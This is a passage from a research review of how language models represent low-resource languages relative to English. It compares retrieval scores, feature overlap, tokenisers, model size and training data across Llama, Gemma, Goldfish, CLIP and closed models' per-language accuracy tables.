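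In all four models, the scores were low in the early layers, highest in the middle and lower again near the output. A fifth model, trained on equal parts of the other four languages and no English, had the same pattern, with its peak in layers 5 and 6 of 12. A shared middle region therefore formed without English or a dominant language.

Raising the share of English in the training text drew the other languages closer to English, even as each one's own share fell from 20 to 2.5 percent. Their features overlapped with English features by 77 percent at the lowest share of English and 84 percent at the highest. The other languages' features overlapped with each other by 89 percent.

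That range doesn't reach low-resource languages, since its lower end of 2.5 percent is more than 500 times Amharic's share of Common Crawl. The researchers also trained four-layer models with 69 million parameters, which didn't show the rise and fall. They suggest that a shared middle region needs a minimum model size. But these small models learned from simple stories instead of web text, so size wasn't the only difference.

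Extra training in Arabic, Chinese or German changed a model's last layers the most. Apparently, the model could already represent the content in its middle layers and mainly got better at turning it into words. The tokeniser also often broke Arabic words into small fragments that the first layers had to reassemble, even though it was trained on equal amounts of all five languages.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a BLOOM model with about 1 billion parameters. It compared the ten most influential features for each language at different points in training. Overlap increased during training and was highest among English, French, Spanish and Portuguese. Arabic, with 5 percent of the training text, eventually shared more features than Hindi, with 2 percent, even though Hindi is related to the European languages and Arabic is not. The difference in training text may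 explain this. Two languages are weak evidence, but the finding is consistent with the Serbian results.

### What an English dictionary leaves out

A dictionary trained mostly on English describes other languages less well because autoencoder training reduces the average error in rebuilding hidden states, which favors features that are often useful in the training data.

Suppose researchers train a dictionary on a billion tokens in roughly the proportions of Common Crawl. English would contribute about 400 million tokens (40 percent) and Amharic about 46,000. A concept that comes up once in 10,000 tokens would occur about 40,000 times in English and five times in Amharic. If the model represents the concept in the same direction in both languages, the English examples are enough to produce a feature that works for both. If the Amharic direction is even slightly different, five examples will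 almost certainly not produce a separate feature. According to *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026), autoencoders trained only on English represent rare language-specific features and correlations between languages weakly or not at all.

Feature overlap is hard to compare between languages unless researchers also report how well the autoencoder reconstructs the model's hidden states in each language. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) points out that manipulating features cannot affect the part of a hidden state that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. It therefore measures fidelity, which is 1 minus the size of the error relative to the size of the hidden state. If fidelity were 0.8 for English and 0.5 for Amharic, the features would cover much less of what the model represents in Amharic. Low overlap could then mean either that the model represents the two languages differently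 or that the autoencoder missed what they share.

Weak activation can also lower the overlap. *Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that features had significantly lower activation values in medium-to-low-resource languages, particularly in the early layers. Many autoencoders, including those that Karne used, treat a feature as inactive when its value is below a threshold. Suppose 100 features are active on an English sentence, and the Amharic translation activates the same 100, but half of them too weakly to pass the threshold. The overlap is then 0.5 even though the model uses the same features for both sentences, and an audit that relies on one of the weak features would miss the concept in Amharic.

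Features that respond to almost any text raise the overlap instead, so a baseline from unrelated sentences is needed. *LangFIR* (2026) describes two in Llama 3.1 8B, one active 88 percent of the time and another that responds to headings and punctuation. If a dictionary has few features that fit Amharic, these generic features will make up more of the active set for Amharic text than for English.

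The measured amount of sharing also depends on how researchers define a shared feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) counted only 503 language-shared features among 2 million in Llama 3.2 1B. Its method looks for features linked to particular groups of languages, so this count and Gemma's 90 percent measure different things.

Training the dictionary on equal amounts of text from each language reduces the bias, and the transcoder study did this for its five languages. It would be harder with many languages, because the language with the least text would limit how much could be used from the others, unless the researchers repeated its text many times. The whole Mossi collection has about 800,000 words, which is many times what each of Bogdanov and Huang's small Llama dictionaries trained on but far too little for a dictionary with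 30 million features.

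## Does size or training data bring a language in?

Comparisons within one model family vary the number of parameters and keep the training text roughly the same. Comparisons between families of similar size vary the text, although developers differ in other ways too. The differences between families are large. Among the models that Kargaran and colleagues scored, a 9-billion-parameter Google model matches Amharic sentences to their English translations twice as often as Meta's Llama 3.1 70B does. Training text seems to make the larger difference where a developer has collected text in a language. Size also helps languages with little text, but less.

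### Eight models of similar size

The table gives each model's best-layer retrieval score on FLORES, averaged over the 116 languages used for the Llama 3.1 comparison, and its accuracy on the Belebele reading test.

| Model | Retrieval score | Reading, English | Reading, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1.7 7B | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Llama 1 7B | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
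| Mistral 0.3 7B | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.77 |

The eight smaller models range from 0.20 to 0.72. That is more than four times the gain from Llama 3.1 8B to 70B.

General ability explains only part of the range in retrieval scores. OLMo, which the Allen Institute for AI trained on mostly English text, scores far higher than Llama 1 in English reading but much lower in retrieval. Mistral 7B and Gemma 1 have almost equal English reading scores, yet Gemma 1's retrieval score is 0.12 higher, a difference about as large as Llama 3.1's gain from nearly nine times the parameters. Kargaran and colleagues think Mistral probably does worse in other languages because its alignment is weaker.

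### A 9-billion model against a 70-billion one

Llama 3.1 70B still scores higher than Gemma 2 9B on average, but the order changes from language to language. These are best-layer scores divided by each model's English reading accuracy.

| Language | Gemma 1 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Zulu | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
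| Telugu | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Sinhala | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Tigrinya | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Khmer | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.62 |
| Odia | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| Uyghur | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Yoruba | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.32 |

Gemma 2 is well ahead of the 70B model on Amharic but far behind it on Uyghur and Odia, so size alone doesn't explain the scores. The simplest explanation is that Google's training data had more usable Amharic and Zulu, and Meta's had more Uyghur and Odia. This is an inference from the scores, because neither company has published how much text it used in each language.

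Some of these differences are small enough to be noise. With 100 test sentences, the 9-point lead in Sinhala is close to the sampling error. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B also differ by 9 points in Sinhala (0.21 and 0.30), although their averages are almost identical. The leads in Amharic (27 points), Odia (39) and Uyghur (52) are far too large to be noise.

Gemma 2's lead in Amharic could come from something other than its training text, but neither its tokeniser nor a longer training run explains it. Its vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, twice the size of Llama 3.1's, might suit Amharic better, but Gemma 1 has the same tokeniser and scored only 0.19. Gemma 2 9B also trained on fewer tokens than Llama 3.1, about 8 trillion compared with about 15 trillion.

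The way Google trained Gemma 2 9B is harder to rule out as an explanation for its lead. The model learned to imitate a larger model's predictions, a technique called distillation, as well as to predict the next token of real text. If the larger model had already connected Amharic to English, the smaller one could have learned that connection from those predictions. Some of Gemma 2's lead may therefore come from the larger model's size.

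A language may gain little from a related one. In Gemma 2, Amharic has climbed from near the floor to 0.52, but its relative Tigrinya has reached only 0.11.

### From Llama 2 to Llama 3

Llama 3 8B has about a billion more parameters than Llama 2 7B, and its average retrieval score is 0.65, up from 0.25. This increase of 0.41 is more than three times the gain from 8 to 70 billion parameters in Llama 3.1.

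Meta changed at least three other things between Llama 2 and Llama 3. Training grew from about 2 trillion tokens to about 15 trillion. The vocabulary grew from 32,000 tokens to 128,000, of which Meta set aside about 28,000 for languages other than English. The mix of languages also changed. Kargaran and colleagues reproduce Meta's count for Llama 2, in which English makes up 89.7 percent of the data, 26 other languages together make up about 1.9 percent, and the remaining 8.4 percent is unidentified and includes some program code. If these shares hold for tokens, the 26 languages had about 38 billion tokens in total. Llama 3's roughly 1.2 trillion multilingual tokens would be about thirty times as many.

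Several widely used languages, including Greek, Thai and Turkish, each made up less than 0.005 percent of Llama 2's training data, the minimum share for Meta to list a language. That is at most about 100 million tokens per language. These languages make a useful test because Llama 3 was clearly trained on much more text in them.

| Language | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
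| Greek | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Thai | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Turkish | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Hausa | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Uyghur | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Amharic | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Yoruba | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Twi | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.49 |

Scores for Greek, Thai and Turkish rose from almost nothing to near the ceiling in a model of about the same size. Amharic, Yoruba and Twi gained nothing from the new generation, although they also had the larger vocabulary and longer training run, most likely because Llama 3's training data still held little text in them. Their scores rose only with the 70B model, by 16 to 24 points. The average therefore combines gains from new text in the languages Meta had found text for with smaller gains from extra parameters in those it had mostly missed.

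The rise in the average from Llama 2 to Llama 3 probably overstates the effect of the new training text, because Llama 2 is an oddly low starting point. It scored only 0.77 for French, while Llama 1, an older model with the same tokeniser and half the training tokens, scored 0.99. A shortage of French can't explain this, since French was among the best-supplied languages in Llama 2's training data. Measured from Llama 1, the rise to Llama 3 is 0.29, still more than twice the gain from model size.

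The comparison also depends on the test sentences. On Bible verses, size brought the larger gain. Llama 3.1 70B gained 0.24 over the 8B version, while Llama 3 8B gained 0.15 over Llama 2, though memorised verses may have inflated the 70B model's gain.

### How much does the tokeniser matter?

A tokeniser that has no entry for a letter splits it into bytes, the units in which computers store text. An unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, a Greek or Hebrew letter two, and a Thai or Ethiopic letter three. In the worst case, a five-letter Amharic word becomes 15 tokens, while a common English word of the same length is one token.

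Meyer and Buys found that the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that the first layer takes as input, already separated Amharic from the other languages they studied.

Llama 2's scores suggest that script can matter more than the amount of text when there is very little of it. Twi, which uses Latin letters, scored 0.29, while Greek, which has far more text on the web, scored 0.04. Twi lost this advantage in the next generation, when Greek rose to 0.99 and Twi stayed where it was.

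A small vocabulary doesn't stop a language from aligning. Mistral 7B has a vocabulary of about 33,000 tokens, hardly more than Llama 2's, but it scored 0.69 for Greek, 0.56 for Hebrew and 0.38 for Thai, while Llama 2 scored 0.04 for each. Llama 1's tokeniser splits Arabic almost into single letters, as Kargaran and colleagues point out, yet Arabic scored 0.41 in its own script and only 0.12 when romanised, a form that is easier to tokenise but less familiar to the model. Poor tokenisation may well raise the amount of text a language needs, since Thai, which takes three bytes per letter, scored lowest of the three languages in Mistral.

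### One small model per language

Each Goldfish model is trained on a single language, so languages don't compete within a model. Zhou and colleagues found that the CKA between these models rose with every increase in training text. The models trained on 5 and 10 megabytes both have 39 million parameters, and those trained on 100 and 1,000 megabytes both have 125 million. Comparing models of the same size therefore measures the effect of data fairly directly, and CKA rose with more text at both sizes.

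That series covered nine languages with plenty of text. For four languages with less text, Zhou and colleagues tested only the 1,000-megabyte models, comparing each with English. The last column is corrected for chance as described earlier.

| English paired with | Layer | Translations | Unrelated sentences | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagalog | Middle | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Swahili | Middle | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
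| Northern Uzbek | Middle | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| Amharic | Middle | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| French | Last | 0.86 | 0.24 | 0.82 |
| Chinese | Last | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.77 |

Tagalog and Swahili do about as well as Chinese, Uzbek is slightly behind, and only Amharic is clearly lower. The layers compared differ, but Zhou and colleagues found that CKA changes little with depth.

Much of the problem therefore lies in the data. If grammar or distance from English made Swahili or Uzbek hard to align, a separate model for either language should arrange meanings differently from the English one, but it mostly doesn't. Size can't be the obstacle either, because 125 million parameters were enough, a sixty-fourth as many as in Llama 3.1 8B. A small model with its own tokeniser and a fair amount of text arranges meanings much as the English model does.

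Larger single-language models did no better. Zhou and colleagues also compared five models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters from different research groups. These models had an average CKA of 0.71, while the much smaller Goldfish models averaged 0.78 on the same test set. This is only weak evidence that size adds little, because the Goldfish models share a design and training recipe, which probably raises their score.

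Differences between languages have some effect. Across 36 pairs of the nine languages, the strongest predictor of CKA was the difference in sentence structure, with a rank correlation of −0.64. How badly the two models predicted text in their own languages was the next strongest, at −0.43, excluding predictors that simply restate distance. A language far from English may therefore need more text to reach the same score.

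Many languages have less than 1,000 megabytes of text. Meyer and Buys place Yoruba, Igbo and Zulu in the group with roughly 100 to 500 megabytes of web text each, and Twi, Ewe and Lingala in the group with less than 100. The HPLT collection has 5.3 million words of Northern Sotho, which is under 30 megabytes. The four languages in the table are at the better-supplied end of the low-resource range, and the drop in CKA at smaller volumes suggests that Ewe or Northern Sotho would do worse, though nobody has shown how much worse.

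Llama 3.1's training data may also have included less than 1,000 megabytes of Amharic. Languages other than English make up about 60 percent of pages in Common Crawl, and Amharic makes up 0.0046 percent. If Meta kept the non-English languages in those proportions, about 90 million of the 1.2 trillion multilingual tokens would be Amharic. That is under 300 megabytes if each token is one three-byte letter. The real figure could be several times higher or lower.

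The low-resource results are also harder to interpret because the training text contained more English. Zhou and colleagues checked samples of the training text for stray languages. In the nine main languages, at most 0.1 percent of lines were English, compared with 1.5 percent in Swahili. At 1,000 megabytes, that is about 15 megabytes of English, more than the entire training text of either of the two smallest Goldfish models. Tagalog had about half as much. This English text could account for some of the match with English.

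CKA also doesn't measure orientation, so a language can have enough text for its meanings to be arranged like those of English and still lack whatever aligns the two in a shared model.

### Two image models in which the gap grew

The clearest case of a larger model with a wider gap comes from CLIP, a type of model that places images and text in one space, so that a picture of a car lies near the word "car". *Language-Conditioned Visual Grounding with CLIP Multilingual* (de Curtò, Liz and de Zarzà, 2026) compared two multilingual versions across thirteen languages. The larger has 632 million parameters for processing images, about seven times as many as the smaller.

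They translated 11 nouns, such as "bus", "road" and "traffic sign", and ran each on 210 photographs of street scenes. The model compares the word with every patch of the photograph, and the patches that fit best form a region. The score is the overlap between the regions for a Basque word and its English equivalent, calculated like feature overlap. It is 1 when the two regions are identical.

| Average overlap with English | Smaller model | Larger model |
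|---|---|---|
| Nine high-resource languages | 0.612 | 0.608 |
| Arabic, Basque and Luxembourgish | 0.498 | 0.465 |
| Gap | 0.114 | 0.143 |

The larger model was no better for the high-resource languages and worse on average for the other three. Basque's score fell by 0.056 and Luxembourgish's by 0.076, while Arabic's rose by 0.033. Without Arabic, which few researchers would call low-resource, the gap would have widened about twice as much. The gap also widened on a second measure, which compares the two languages' rankings of all the points in a photograph, so the result doesn't depend on where the researchers drew the edges of a region.

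The Basque and Luxembourgish words still produced strong matches. In the larger model, the average peak match for the three low-resource languages was 91 percent of the English peak, but the peak was often in the wrong part of the picture. A filter that discards weak matches would have kept most of these errors.

De Curtò and colleagues explain the split by tokenisation and scarce data. Arabic and Chinese are common in the image captions used to train both models, but the tokeniser cuts them into many pieces, which a larger model handles better. Basque and Luxembourgish are scarce in the captions, so a larger model has nothing more to learn from. This explanation would also fit Llama 3.1, in which Khmer and Odia gained a great deal from size despite their scripts. It is a guess in both cases, since nobody varied the training text or the tokeniser.

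There are good reasons not to apply the result to language models. The two CLIP models differ in both their image and text encoders, so the image side may account for some of the change. The larger model also divides a photograph into a finer grid, about 256 patches instead of 49, which affects how regions overlap. The 2,310 observations per language come from only 11 nouns, so one odd translation distorts 210 of them, and the paper's tiny p-values are much weaker evidence than they appear. In the language model Llama 3.1, Basque's retrieval score rose slightly with size, from 0.84 to 0.89.

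### Adding text to a finished model

A developer can hold size fixed and continue training a finished model on one language. Alignment is already uneven before this extra training. In *High-Dimensional Interlingual Representations of Large Language Models*, Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2025) examined 31 languages, 13 of them low-resource by their own classification. They used models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Aya Expanse families. Cohere built Aya Expanse specifically to be multilingual.

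Alignment between two languages was measured by correlating each neuron's values on a set of sentences with its values on the translations, then averaging over the neurons in a layer. Aya Expanse has the gap despite its size and deliberately multilingual design. Correlations were high between high-resource languages and lower when a pair included a low-resource language. Languages from the same family or region also had higher correlations. Liu and Niehues found the same pattern with a retrieval test.

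Wilie and colleagues also propose a score for a single language. For every sentence, they look up which languages its nearest neighbours belong to. B is the share of sentences whose neighbours include at least a set number of other languages, and R is the share of all other languages that turn up as a neighbour at least once. The score is

2BR / (B + R)

so a language with B = 0.3 and R = 0.8 gets 0.44. A single stray neighbour is enough to count a language towards R, and a neighbour counts even if it is not a translation of the sentence. The score therefore shows how well languages mix, which is a weaker property than matching meanings.

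In one study, a multilingual model trained further on maths problems in one language got worse at maths in other languages. Its languages also mixed less, beginning in the early layers. Freezing those layers during this training kept the mixing at its previous level and improved results in the other languages. Training on more text in one language can therefore reduce the mixing between a model's languages, which complicates the idea that adding text in a missing language is enough to bring it in.

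Meyer and Buys trained separate copies of their nine Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models on real text in each of ten African languages, including Amharic, Yoruba and Oromo, with one pass through a filtered web collection. They then measured crowding in the last layer, where it is associated with scarce text in all nine models. The extra text changed crowding only slightly in the larger models. The average cosine between random tokens fell by 0.02 in Llama 3.1 8B and by 0.004 in Qwen3 8B, and it rose by 0.05 in Gemma 3 12B.

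They then repeated the training with a penalty on crowding. The average cosine fell by 0.20 in Llama 3.1 8B and by 0.69 in Qwen3 8B, but results on African-language tests improved only marginally, and only in the larger models. The biggest gains were in maths problems, the hardest of the tests. If removing most of the crowding helps so little, crowding is probably more a symptom of scarce text than what holds these languages back. Crowding is also a property of a single language, so reducing it doesn't necessarily improve the match with English.

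### A few thousand translated sentences

Translations, as distinct from plain text, seem to help a lot even in small amounts. The rotations that brought retrieval between the Goldfish models to 89 percent needed only about 4,000 translated sentences per language pair. At about 20 words a sentence, that is 80,000 words, a tenth of the whole Mossi collection. More flexible mappings, which could stretch the states as well as rotate them, did worse, at about 81 percent. EuroLLM's gains after its developers switched to texts that exist in many languages may also be a sign that translations help.

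This is less certain to work for Mossi. Zhou and colleagues tested the rotation only on the nine languages with plenty of text, and a rotation can only line up arrangements that already resemble each other. Wider models also need more sentences, because fully determining a rotation takes about as many sentence pairs as the hidden state has dimensions, roughly 770 for a Goldfish model and 8,200 for Llama 3.1 70B. FLORES has about 2,000 public sentences per language, which is enough for Goldfish but not for Llama. Fewer pairs may be enough in practice, because most of the variation in Goldfish states runs along a few dozen directions.

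Howe and Wingate's models learned to translate between copies of English but still stored them separately, so training on translations may not be enough to make a model store languages together. Fitting a rotation between two languages' representations after training avoids that problem but leaves the model itself unchanged.

### An experiment that would tell them apart

To separate the effect of size from that of data, researchers would need to train models of several sizes on several amounts of text in one language, with everything else fixed. Turkish would be a good choice because it has plenty of clean text, which they could cut to 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 megabytes without changing its quality. Three sizes, four amounts of text and three random starting states would require 36 models. Mukherjee and colleagues trained 40, but those had only 310 million parameters each. Training a set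 with models of up to 8 billion parameters would cost far more.

This would show, for example, how many times more parameters have the same effect on the retrieval score as ten times more Turkish text. That number may well change along the grid. Judging by Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, I expect extra parameters to help most in the middle, where there is enough text for the larger model to learn from but not enough for the smaller one, and very little at 10 megabytes.

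In this grid, the researchers should measure retrieval both on the raw hidden states and after fitting a rotation. If a language fails the first test and passes the second, the model has learned its meanings but not connected them to English, and translations might help more than either size or plain text. They should also vary the total amount of training text, because cutting Turkish to a tenth reduces both its amount and its share of the training data. Howe and Wingate's argument about languages that a model learns separately is about the share, and the Goldfish results are about the amount.

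Existing models would allow tests that need less computing. Apertus comes in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and its developers have published the training data, so the Llama 3.1 comparison could be repeated with a known number of tokens for every language. BLOOM, which also has documented training data, would add smaller models, from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters. Comparing the retrieval scores of the models that Meyer and Buys adapted to African languages before and after the extra training would show the effect of text alone at nine fixed sizes.

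## What can be said about the largest models, whose internals are closed?

Computing a retrieval score requires a model's hidden states, which outsiders can't read for Anthropic's and OpenAI's leading models because the companies keep the weights private. Kargaran and colleagues point out that developers of closed models could run the test themselves and publish the results. Apart from Anthropic's feature overlap for English, French and Chinese, the two companies publish only accuracy by language. Accuracy indicates fairly well which of a model's languages are better aligned than others, but not how well aligned any of them is. The published tables also leave out the languages most likely to be missing from the shared space.

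### How closely accuracy follows alignment

Kargaran and colleagues compared retrieval scores with accuracy on three multiple-choice tests in nine open models. Across the languages of one model, the correlation averaged 0.90. It was 0.93 when they measured retrieval on FLORES sentences and 0.88 on Bible verses. Every question has four options, so a model that understands nothing of a language should still get a quarter of the answers right. That gives an idealised conversion:

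accuracy = 1/4 + 3/4 × retrieval score × English accuracy

In Llama 3.1 8B, the fitted slopes were between 0.57 and 0.68 instead of 0.75, so accuracy rose a little less with alignment than the formula predicts.

This relationship holds across the languages of one model but can fail between two models. Llama 2 matched more sentences with their translations than OLMo did, but it answered fewer reading questions correctly in languages other than English. Kargaran and colleagues attribute this to Llama 2's weak English, which left it less ability to transfer to other languages. A correlation across languages may also have a common cause, because languages with plenty of training text tend to have both good alignment and good accuracy.

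### Inserting the English hidden states

Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Can you map it to English?*, looked for a direct link by comparing individual questions within one language. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in English and split them by whether it also got them right in the other language. Under one of their three measures, a question counts as aligned if its text plus an answer is closer to the translation of both than to a version with a different answer.

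In Llama 3.1 8B, questions the model got right in both languages were aligned more often in 30 of 33 comparisons, but only 8 of the differences were statistically significant. The 33 comparisons apply three measures to the same 11 sets of questions, so they are not fully independent.

The second experiment used 148 reading questions that the model had answered correctly in English but wrongly in Italian. When the researchers copied the English hidden state at the second-to-last token into the Italian run at layer 14, the model switched to the right answer in 68.9 percent of cases. Some of those switches could have happened because the state carried the letter of the correct option, so the researchers repeated the test with states from unrelated English questions that had the same correct letter. For 41.2 percent of the 148 questions, only the state from the matching question corrected the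 answer.

This is good evidence that the content of the middle layers affects the answer. It is weaker evidence that misalignment caused the errors, because the inserted state comes from a run that was heading toward the right answer, so it may contain part of the solution. The researchers tested this only in Llama 3.1 8B and in languages that Meta officially supports. A retrieval score misses some of what goes wrong in those languages. Retrieval matched every French test sentence in this model, yet Ravisankar and colleagues measured reading accuracy at 72.0 percent in French and 80.3 percent in English.

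### Better alignment without better transfer

Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026), in *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, increased alignment to test whether accuracy would improve. They used XLM-R, a 270-million-parameter encoder, which is a model that reads text in both directions and produces hidden states rather than text. They trained copies to bring translations closer together in four language pairs, three of them including Kazakh. Then they trained each copy in English to tag parts of speech and sort sentences by topic, and tested it in nine languages.

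Translations generally moved closer together in the middle layers, but accuracy hardly changed when the English training could alter the whole model. Topic accuracy started at 88 percent and ended between 4 points lower and 1 point higher. Tagging accuracy started at 72 percent and ended between 3 points lower and 4 points higher. Veitsman and colleagues found that the parameter changes that improve alignment were often nearly unrelated to those that improve the task, especially for tagging.

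The result was different when they froze the model and trained only a simple classifier on its hidden states. Copies trained to match whole sentences gained 10 to 15 points on topic classification, from a baseline of 72 percent. Copies trained only to match words lost 6 to 20 points, but that method had also failed to bring languages closer in the middle layers. Alignment therefore helped a simple classifier on a sentence-level task, and the benefit mostly disappeared once further training changed the hidden states.

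XLM-R is much smaller than Claude or GPT and works differently, so these numbers don't carry over to them. But they do show that alignment can rise while accuracy stays flat, so equal accuracy in two closed models is weak evidence that their languages are equally well aligned.

### Reaching the answer by another route

Accuracy can also rise when the same model reasons for longer. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers two open-weight models that reason in writing before they answer, with an adjustable level of effort. It reports scores on a version of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic subjects, that professional translators translated into 14 languages. In Yoruba, gpt-oss-120b scored 49.7 percent at low effort and 62.4 percent at high effort, and the gap to English shrank from 36.2 points to 27.6.

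The model has the same parameters at both settings and represents the question in almost exactly the same way. Yet the conversion formula would turn these scores into retrieval scores of 0.38 and 0.55. Kargaran and colleagues fitted the formula to models that answer immediately, and it fails for models that reason first, which now include the leading commercial models.

Some of the reasoning may amount to a written translation. *Language Matters* (2025) started models' reasoning either in English or in the language of the question. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, scored 59.8 percent on Swahili MMLU when it reasoned in English and 23.8 percent when it reasoned in Swahili, which is no better than guessing. In Spanish the choice made no difference. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B did about equally well either way in Swahili (61.1 and 62.2 percent), so the weakness isn't universal.

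A model that answers a Swahili question through English has connected the two languages somehow, but it may do so by translating rather than by sharing one representation of the question. Howe and Wingate's models could translate between copies of English that they stored separately. If a commercial model did something similar, its accuracy scores would suggest good alignment.

### Small and large models of one generation

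With those limits in mind, the tables show that larger models do much better in the languages with the least text. Most developers' tables include only two African languages, Swahili and Yoruba, which have less text on the web than any other language listed. The exception is GPT-4o's 2024 system card, for which OpenAI worked with outside researchers on tests in five African languages. *MGSM-Pro* (2026) is an independent test of school maths. The table shows how many points each model scored below its own English result. On MMLU, gpt-oss was run at high effort.

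| Test | Models | Language | Gap, smaller model | Gap, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | gpt-oss-20b and 120b | French | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| | | Swahili | 24.6 | 17.7 |
| | | Yoruba | 35.2 | 27.6 |
| School maths | gpt-oss-20b and 120b | Swahili | 21.0 | 11.7 |
| | | Yoruba | 43.6 | 20.2 |
| School science | GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o | Swahili | 17.0 | 8.3 |
| | | Yoruba | 50.1 | 29.0 |
| | | Amharic | 51.2 | 23.4 |
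| | | Northern Sotho | 56.5 | 24.8 |

The gaps for all four African languages narrowed in the larger model, while the French gap did not change. But on MMLU, moving to the larger gpt-oss model cut the Yoruba gap by 7.6 points, less than the 8.6 points the 120b model gained by switching from low to high effort.

The two gpt-oss models allow an unusually clean comparison because they share a tokeniser and both have hidden states 2,880 numbers wide, so the width bias in CKA would be the same for both. Their weights are public, so anyone could measure their alignment and compare it with these gaps. The models are closer in size than their names suggest, because each token uses only about 3.6 billion parameters in the smaller model and 5.1 billion in the larger.

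Larger versions of Google's Gemma 3 did better at maths in Yoruba, though the smallest scored very low. The versions with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters solved 7.7, 32.7 and 44.4 percent of the problems in Yoruba, compared with 59.7, 81.5 and 89.1 percent in Swahili. But a larger model doesn't always score higher than a smaller one. DeepSeek V3 solved 66.1 percent of the Yoruba problems, 10 percentage points less than gpt-oss-120b, despite having more than five times as many parameters.

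*MGSM-Pro* also contains altered versions of the problems, with new names, new numbers and added irrelevant details. On the most heavily altered version, the Yoruba gap for gpt-oss-120b was 31.0 points instead of 20.2. Scores on the original problems may therefore overstate what the model can do in Yoruba.

### From one generation to the next

Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page of its developer documentation, lists accuracy in each language as a percentage of the same model's English score. A Yoruba score of 87 therefore means that accuracy is 13% lower in Yoruba than in English, a gap of at most 13 percentage points. The table combines the current page with earlier versions, which used the same translated MMLU as OpenAI. The current page uses Global-MMLU, an extension of MMLU to 42 languages.

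| Test | Model | French | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated MMLU | Haiku 3.5 | 95.3 | 64.7 | 46.1 |
| | Haiku 4.5 | 95.7 | 78.3 | 52.7 |
| | Sonnet 3.5 v2 | 96.2 | 83.9 | 64.9 |
| | Sonnet 3.7 | 96.9 | 89.2 | 76.7 |
| | Sonnet 4 | 97.1 | 87.1 | 76.4 |
| | Sonnet 4.5 | 97.5 | 91.1 | 79.7 |
| | Opus 4.1 | 97.9 | 89.8 | 80.3 |
| Global-MMLU | Haiku 5.5 | 97.7 | 94.0 | 87.0 |
| | Sonnet 5.5 | 98.7 | 96.9 | 93.6 |
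| | Opus 5.5 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 96.3 |
| | Fable 5.2 | 99.6 | 99.2 | 98.5 |

Anthropic doesn't publish parameter counts, but Haiku is its small, cheap line. In the 4.5 generation, Haiku was within 2 points of Sonnet in French but 27 points behind it in Yoruba. In the 5.5 generation, the Yoruba gap was less than 7 points.

It is unclear how much the hidden states contributed to these gains. The largest gain between Sonnet models on the translated MMLU was almost 12 points in Yoruba, from 3.5 v2 to 3.7, but Anthropic ran 3.7 with extended thinking and 3.5 v2 without it. From 3.7 to 4, both run with extended thinking, Yoruba didn't improve. The jump to the 5.5 generation combines new models, a new test and the highest effort setting, and the reported results don't separate their effects.

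OpenAI's tables show slower progress. The table of scores by language in its gpt-oss card includes three of its closed reasoning models but has no English row, so the comparison here is with French. Yoruba was 20.0 points behind French in o3-mini, 16.6 in its successor o4-mini and 12.6 in the larger o3. OpenAI's *GPT-5*, the system card for the next family, lists gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3. According to Slator's *ChatGPT5 Multilingual Performance*, a translation trade press report, gpt-5-thinking was only marginally better than o3 in Swahili and Yoruba, and slightly worse in French, German, Spanish, Italian and Arabic.

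### Kazakh and Mongolian

Independent tests can cover languages that developers leave out. In *Left Behind*, Beibitkhan (2026) tested eight models in Kazakh and Mongolian, which the paper classes as low-resource. The models included the closed Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1. Each model answered 50 hand-translated questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers for accuracy, fluency and completeness. The average total score was 90.7 percent in English, 76.9 in Kazakh and 74.0 in Mongolian, so the gaps with English were 13.8 and 16.7 points.

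Much of this comes from one model, Cohere's Aya Expanse, which scored 82.3 percent in English but 15.7 in Kazakh and 4.7 in Mongolian. It often answered the Kazakh questions in Kyrgyz, a related language. Without it, the average gaps would be about 6 and 8 points. For the five models that Beibitkhan calls English-first (the four closed ones and Llama 4 Maverick), they were 4.0 and 4.9 points. The Kyrgyz answers also show that accuracy can understate alignment, since a model may represent a Kazakh question well and still fail to write Kazakh.

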